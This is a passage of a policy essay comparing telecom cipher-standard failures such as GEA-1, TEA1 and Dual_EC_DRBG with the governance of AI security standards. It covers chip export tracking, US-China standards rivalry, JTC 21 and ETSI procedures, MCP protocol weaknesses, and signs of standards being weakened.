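Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are.

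China objected before the bill became law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions but published no evidence that the H20 contained one. China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, which gave the regulator another reason to make buyers nervous.

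Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. In a statement on 5 August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never contain them, because a control built into hardware is a permanent flaw that attackers can exploit. He cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. Reber accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

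Nvidia's later decisions have made that distinction less clear. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. A year later, days before its chief executive was due to testify to a Senate committee, it said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export control agency, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). These customers can no longer choose whether to run the software, even if Nvidia has not built a control into the chip.

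The industry's objections to a legal requirement have also become less convincing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Foster wants the bill to pass and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement a few weeks later is consistent with his account, though checking some customers' chips with software may be easier than meeting every requirement in the bill. In November senators were still considering adding the measure to the annual defence bill.

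A location check need not make a chip less secure or expose its owner's data and models if it can only report where the chip is. A function that let someone else switch the chip off or read what it was processing would be much more dangerous, because an intruder might gain control of it, as happened with the wiretap function in Athens. If Congress requires location checks without limiting what they can do, whoever writes the technical specification will have to set those limits.

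### National advantage

China and the United States both want their own technology to become the basis of international standards. China has pursued this since at least 2018 under its China Standards 2035 strategy. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin find in *Strategic technology competition revisited* that the Chinese state now leaves more of the work to companies. The state also encourages open-source AI, partly so that foreign developers will build on Chinese systems. As Western markets have closed to some Chinese products and Chinese proposals have met more scepticism in international committees, the government has paid more attention to developing countries, including in its 2025 action plan for global AI governance.

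The United States published its first national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies in May 2023. The strategy treated standards as a matter of national security but kept experts and industry in charge of the technical work. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, proposing to export American standards together with American chips and models and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. One of its complaints was that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for face recognition.

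China and the United States accuse each other of political interference. Analysts at a Chinese government think tank, quoted by Zhu and colleagues, call the American approach a "high-intensity government intervention model". Western officials often describe China's approach in similar terms.

A government can seek a national advantage without weakening a standard, as China did when it got its ZUC cipher into 4G without reducing anyone's security. But a government's reasons can be hard to judge, as an earlier dispute over wireless networks shows. In 2003 China planned to require its own security protocol, WAPI, in all wireless devices sold there, because it feared that the American-led Wi-Fi standards could allow foreign surveillance. The United States called this a trade barrier. China backed down, although some government departments still have to use WAPI. Dual_EC_DRBG later showed that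 such fears were plausible, but a country can also use the same argument to protect its manufacturers.

Rivalry can also lead committees to judge a proposal by its sponsor. In September 2019 Huawei, two Chinese operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU study a replacement for the internet's basic protocols. According to Wouters, the United Kingdom and the EU's members replied that they saw no evidence that it was needed, and they feared it would divide the internet into locally controlled networks. Those objections were substantive, but if governments reject proposals just because they are Chinese or American, they may lose a good security measure, as ISO may have done when it refused the NSA's ciphers.

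#### China's draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology already public as open source. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

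In the 1990s a weak cipher was easier to export than a strong one. Reports on the Chinese draft don't suggest that a less secure AI model would also be easier to export. American chip controls led Nvidia to make an export version, the H20, but Nvidia reduced its computing power, not the buyer's protection against attackers. A government that wants to keep a rival's AI behind can limit its capability without weakening its security, whereas limiting a cipher mainly means weakening the protection it gives.

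An official could still privately demand a security concession in return for a licence, as French officials may have done in the 1990s. China's final rules could carry the same risk, depending partly on whether the ministry publishes its criteria.

### Why governments also want secure AI

Governments use AI in their own offices, armed forces and infrastructure, so they have a strong reason to want it to be secure. In November 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies published guidelines on developing AI systems securely, and agencies from 16 other countries endorsed them. The guidelines ask developers to consider threats from the design stage onwards, protect their models and data, and plan for incidents. In April 2024 the NSA and partner agencies published advice for organisations that install AI systems built by others. The British government wrote the code of practice that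 became EN 304 223, ETSI's AI security standard.

Governments particularly fear that a supplier could secretly control a system they depend on. The American defence department at first justified its action against Anthropic by arguing that the company had backdoor access to Claude after installation. It later backed away from this argument, and the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. China's regulator raised a similar fear about Nvidia, also without publishing evidence. Both governments would benefit from a standard that let customers check for hidden access.

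Governments may want AI to be secure before the technology is ready for a standard. *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a workshop of the ITU's security group at which one presentation placed AI agents at a stage where standards are still premature or somewhat early.

An agency that gives protective advice may still have other aims. The NSA advised on AES and a few years later supplied Dual_EC_DRBG. An intelligence agency may want strong security at home and weak security abroad. This is harder if both countries use the same AI software, because a weakness in a shared standard would also expose the agency's own country. The NSA may have thought Dual_EC_DRBG avoided this problem, because probably only whoever chose its constants could exploit it.

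### Has a state weakened an AI security standard?

No public case appears to show a state weakening an AI security standard, so the evidence for protective motives is stronger. But that evidence consists largely of documents that governments chose to publish, and a government would have no reason to announce that it had asked for a weaker standard.

The lack of a known case is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the telecom cases took so long to become public. GEA-1's weakness came to light after 23 years and TEA1's after about 26. Dual_EC_DRBG took only seven years to discredit, but that required a leak.

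AI security standards have existed for far less time than it took to discover the weakness in GEA-1. If an intelligence agency had obtained a concession in JTC 21's cybersecurity standard, which is due in January 2027, and it took just as long to discover, the public would learn about it around 2050.

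## How far does the telecom record carry over to AI?

The case for expecting trouble from AI standards is an argument by analogy with two premises:

1. Telecom standards were weak or late where an influential party gained from that, outsiders could not inspect the result, and nobody could compel a repair.
2. The bodies that write AI standards work under the same three conditions.

If both are true, AI standards will probably fail in similar ways. Ten Oever and Becker drew part of this inference. They found that 3GPP responded slowly to each of the three known flaws they studied, and they cited the EU's plan to leave questions of "ethical AI" to standards bodies as a recent example of the trust that their findings put in doubt.

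The first premise is too broad, though, and the second is only partly true.

### Which condition did the damage?

| Case | Who stood to gain from weaker protection? | Could outsiders inspect it? | Who could refuse or repair it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 and TEA1 | Governments that controlled exports | No | Nobody outside a closed group | Weak for more than 20 years |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | The NSA | Yes, except for the origin of the constants | NIST, which relied on the NSA | Very probably weakened |
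| SS7 | Spies, and operators that leased out numbers | Yes | Each operator, and Ofcom for British numbers | Still insecure |
| Simon and Speck | The NSA, if it could break them | Yes | ISO's national experts | Refused |
| Identity encryption in 5G | Police | Yes | 3GPP's members | Adopted, but optional |

Someone stood to gain from weaker protection in all five cases, including the two that ended fairly well, so a motive predicts little by itself. Secrecy is also a poor predictor, since Dual_EC_DRBG and SS7 were weak even though outsiders could inspect both. Secrecy mainly affected how long a weakness went unnoticed.

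The outcomes depended mostly on who could block a standard. Manufacturers could not sell GEA-1 or TEA1 abroad without a licence, and NIST depended on the NSA's expertise. Sceptics were able to veto Simon and Speck, and the police had no veto over 5G. A better first premise is that telecom standards were weak where a party that wanted them weak controlled something the others needed. Secrecy then hid the weakness, and a lack of enforcement kept it in use.

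The history of internet protocols supports the point about enforcement. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how slowly secure versions spread, even when the standards were open and the technology worked. The IETF published HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address directory against forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

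Bucknall and colleagues attribute these delays to cost and poor coordination, not to anyone who wanted weak security. Openness had not been enough to get HTTPS widely adopted. It spread after a non-profit service made the necessary certificates free, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal sites. These changes made the secure version cheaper or the insecure one more awkward to keep.

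### Do AI bodies share those conditions?

Companies that sell AI gain from lenient requirements, and they have more time for committee work than their critics. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who make or use AI standards. One said that large technology firms have well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. The ITU, itself a standards body, repeated the criticism in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, found the same imbalance in interviews with members of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Experts from large companies worked in teams, while academics and civil society experts lacked time and money.

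But Roberts and Ziosi heard that some of the companies with the most at stake, including OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI, were largely absent from the traditional standards bodies. These companies can't steer the standards without taking part, though they can ignore them.

Outsiders can inspect more of AI standards than they could of GEA-1 or TEA1. JTC 21 keeps its working papers closed, but it must release each draft for public enquiry, and the public has a right to see the finished text once it has legal effect. Until then, copyright restricts access. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often work with other definitions of robustness because they can't freely read the one in the standards.

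The third condition fits AI worst. The GSM Association could only try to persuade operators to drop a broken cipher, whereas the European Commission can refuse to cite an AI standard, and after a formal objection it can restrict or withdraw one it has already cited. National authorities can also fine companies that break the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux* concludes that the EU has several strong ways to intervene and that the Commission has been unusually active in JTC 21's discussions. It warns that using these powers too freely could damage the legitimacy of European standards, which rests partly on their independence.

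Those powers cover only standards that the Commission has requested. The Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, despite protests from the German industry association Bitkom in *Standardisation Request AI*. ETSI had 56 AI standards published or in progress in November 2025, and Hennessy and Mügge knew of none that was due to become a harmonised standard. So the organisation behind most of the weak ciphers now writes AI standards without a legal review, and nobody can compel repairs to them or to ISO's AI standards.

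The AI bodies therefore share the telecom bodies' motive, some of their secrecy and, outside the EU's requests, their lack of enforcement. No party is known to have the kind of power over the AI bodies that export authorities had over SAGE.

### A weak requirement need not be secret

ETSI had a reason to advertise GEA-1's 64-bit key and keep quiet about its effective strength of 40 bits, because customers can compare the two numbers. AI safety has no equivalent of key length, so a committee can set a low requirement in public and nobody can say how low it is.

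*Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) contrasts the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", with an EU law on boats, which sets the maximum noise in decibels. To turn the AI Act's requirement into a test, somebody has to decide what to measure, how to weigh one measure against another, which data to use, and what score is good enough (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*).

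Their main example is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Suppose 10,000 people use such an app and 20 of them have the disease:

| App | Cancers found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Actually looks for cancer | 18 of 20 | 300 | 97.0% |

Under a standard that required 99% accuracy, the useless app would pass and the useful one would fail. The Commission avoided the crudest version of this mistake by defining accuracy in its request as a system's ability to do its job, which is broader than the statistical measure. But the four choices still have to be made, and a company could argue in an open meeting, with respectable reasons, for the most convenient answer to each.

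Robustness is just as hard to define. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a system is robust only in some respect and against some kind of disturbance. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, but a program that forecasts the spread of a virus may not need to. The technical report on robustness that Europe has adopted from ISO and the IEC only surveys methods and covers only neural networks.

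A committee can also produce vague text without any pressure from companies. Gornet found that standards bodies were "playing it safe" and staying general to avoid hard choices about values, and that the main AI standard might largely repeat existing principles. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) traces the lack of concrete measures in NIST's recent risk frameworks to the failure of its federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s. So a missing threshold is poor evidence of capture. Researchers could test whether GEA-1's weakness arose by chance, but they have no comparable test for a vague word such as "appropriate".

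A standard's numerical threshold can also be wrong for its purpose. Under the four-fifths rule, American officials treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a sign of possible discrimination. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that European standards on bias could be too vague to help or too rigid for the variety of systems they cover. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards backed by specific ones for each field, such as medical scans, where experts can name the disturbances that matter.

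The lack of an agreed measure makes AI standards easier to weaken and the weakening much harder to prove. In one respect, AI users are better off than TEA1 users were, because anyone who reads an AI standard can see that it contains no threshold.

### Models can work alone, but agents have to connect

A phone maker that added a stronger cipher gained nothing until the networks supported it, whereas an AI developer can exceed a standard without anyone else's cooperation. Roberts and Ziosi describe this difference in terms of two kinds of standard. Companies willingly agree on standards that their products need to work together, such as a common railway gauge. Most AI standards are meant to limit harm to other people, and companies usually need an outside reason to follow them.

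The law can give companies a reason to adopt a standard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes that industry helps to write, compared with earlier EU product laws. A large customer can also require a standard in its contracts, and an insurer could make it a condition of cover. But buyers of AI are spread over many industries, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt that any of them has as much power over its suppliers as a dominant retailer does. Their interviewees reported that few companies adopt the international AI standards.

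It is harder in AI than in telecom to weaken everyone's protection through a single standard, because careful developers can do more than the standard requires. A strong standard is also easier to ignore. But if a standard has legal effect, a weak one could protect the least careful company from complaints.

AI agents raise the same problem as telecom because they have to exchange information with other systems. Most agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. About 15 months later, there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

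The need for compatibility with older software is already slowing security fixes in AI. In March 2025 MCP gained an optional way to control access to servers, which many developers could not set up correctly. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested. The protocol moved to a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback for existing software, much as phones continued to support A5/2 for operators that had nothing else.

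In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a more basic weakness in MCP's official toolkits, which run start-up commands without checking them. One proposed fix would have prevented every existing server that relies on these commands from launching. Anthropic answered that the protocol was not flawed, because MCP is designed for commands that come from a trusted source. It said application developers had to add safeguards. That division of responsibility may be reasonable, but SS7's designers also assumed that everyone on the system was trustworthy, and their assumption held only while the system was small.

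Control over MCP is more concentrated than control within any of the telecom bodies. Since December 2025, MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose charter allows at most eight top-level members. The eight, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint one member of the governing board. Members in the next tier share one seat, and the two lowest tiers have none. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have the final say over the protocol itself. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power, and they accept that a small group might improve security faster than a large committee. Unlike SAGE, the group also develops its work in the open. But outsiders have no vote if the group's members decide that a protection costs too much.

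### Updates reach only the models that someone still controls

Replacing A5/2 meant changing phones and networks together. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, so a repair can take days instead of the years the mobile industry needed. Bucknall and colleagues expect some security problems with agents to be solved by better models rather than protocol changes.

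Central updates also undermine the standard. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after a company gets it, because the model keeps changing. A cipher stays the same after its evaluation, but a model that passed a safety test in January may behave differently in June, and customers may not know about the change.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, it can publish a safer version but can't recall the existing copies. Most GEA-1 handsets disappeared as people replaced their phones, but model files don't wear out.

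A weak standard therefore does less harm when a company controls the model centrally, provided the company wants to fix the problem. With released weights, the harm lasts longer than it did in telecoms, so the standard has to be right before release.

### The standards nobody writes about

Histories of telecom security, including the studies behind the first premise, start from known failures. Ten Oever and Becker, for example, chose three flaws that were already public. Historians rarely write about ciphers that worked, so looking only at famous cases makes failure seem more common than it was. Undiscovered weaknesses have the opposite effect, making failure seem less common.

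Counting whole families of ciphers reduces the first problem:

| Ciphers | Number | Known or very likely to be deliberately weakened |
|---|---|---|
| GSM's original ciphers for calls and data | 4 | 3 (A5/1, A5/2, GEA-1) |
| TETRA's original ciphers | 4 | 2 (TEA1, TEA4) |
| 3G, 4G and 5G | 4 | 0 |
| TETRA's 2022 replacements | 3 | 1 (TEA7) |

Five of the eight older ciphers were deliberately weak, compared with one of the seven newer ones. The numbers are small, and researchers have had less time to study the newer designs. But the change came when governments relaxed export controls, and ETSI still gives export rules as its reason for weakening TEA7. This fits the corrected first premise, since most of the weakness disappeared when the licence requirement ended, even though the committees remained.

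American cryptography has a similar record. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) asked why NIST still successfully supplies other countries with strong cryptography after the scandal over Dual_EC_DRBG. Part of the answer, they write, is that breaks of approved cryptographic standards "are quite uncommon", largely because the public vets the standards before adoption.

Research on AI standards has its own selection problem. Much of it concerns bias and fairness, where people disagree about values as well as methods. Roberts and Ziosi chose fairness partly because it is complex, and they don't present it as typical. JTC 21's logging standard could turn out well without anyone studying why.

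### Are standards bodies still the best place for this work?

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still want standards bodies to do the job. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees generally agreed that the bodies have a strong reputation with governments and industry, and 45 countries actively participate in the ISO and IEC committee on AI. Barrett, in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, a report from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that the bodies already have ways to balance commercial and national interests against technical quality. Some of this praise comes from insiders, though, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some people who write standards see every problem as a job for ISO.

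One counterexample comes from the 1980s, when ISO and a predecessor of the ITU's standards arm developed a rival to the internet's basic protocols, with support from European governments and large manufacturers. The process was so slow and the specifications so complex that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were using internet email to organise their work. Roberts and Ziosi reply that companies wanted the internet's protocols to work because they needed to connect. Companies have less reason to write strict safety rules for themselves, so the formal bodies' links to governments matter more for AI.

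One proposal is for standards bodies to write procedures for well-understood problems while faster groups, such as government AI institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, supply the detailed tests. This would speed up the work, since an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months. It would also shift much of the influence to the groups that write the tests, which work more closely with AI companies than the standards bodies do.

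The standards bodies' international reach may also shrink. The EU is considering a ban that could keep suppliers it designates as "high-risk" out of European standards work. According to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes*, ETSI warned that those suppliers might still shape the international versions of the standards, over which Europe would then have less influence.

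For rules with legal effect, the argument for standards bodies is convincing, mainly because the alternatives are companies acting alone or consortia with fewer checks. But it isn't evidence against the prediction that their standards will be weak. The GSM standard's wide reach put the weak cipher A5/2 into phones even in countries that never used it.

### Signs to look for

The corrected argument supports predicting, with some confidence, that AI standards will have vague requirements and optional protections, and will be revised late. It gives much less reason to expect a secret weakness like TEA1's, unless a government gains control over something that AI developers need and uses that control to demand weaker security.

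Outsiders can check part of this by comparing each enquiry draft with the published standard, even if JTC 21's papers stay confidential. For drafts that skip the formal vote, they will have to compare the first edition with the second, because the committee will hold back most changes until the second edition. If the signs in the last two rows of the table have not appeared by the end of 2028, the telecom analogy will have been a poor predictor. Testing the first row will take much longer, since such weaknesses took decades to be discovered in telecoms.

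| Route of influence | What enabled it in telecoms | Do AI bodies meet the condition now? | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state weakens the design | Companies needed export licences, and the ciphers were secret | Not as far as anyone knows. Export rules cover chips and may soon cover Chinese models, but no public rule favours weaker security | A regulator licenses a product only after the developer removes or reduces a protection |
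| A state requires an access function | National laws required wiretapping, and 3GPP had to include the options | Not yet. The US Congress is considering location checks for chips | A law requires remote access to chips or models, and a standards body starts to specify it |
| Companies lower protection to save money | Companies supplied most of the experts, and customers could not compare products | Largely yes | A measurable threshold disappears between drafts, or products that meet the same standard get very different results in the same independent test |
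| Members delay a protection or make it optional | A minority could block proposals, and nobody enforced deadlines | Partly. The Commission can refuse a text, but the committee has already missed its deadlines | "Shall" becomes "should" between drafts, or the main standards lack legal effect when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027 |
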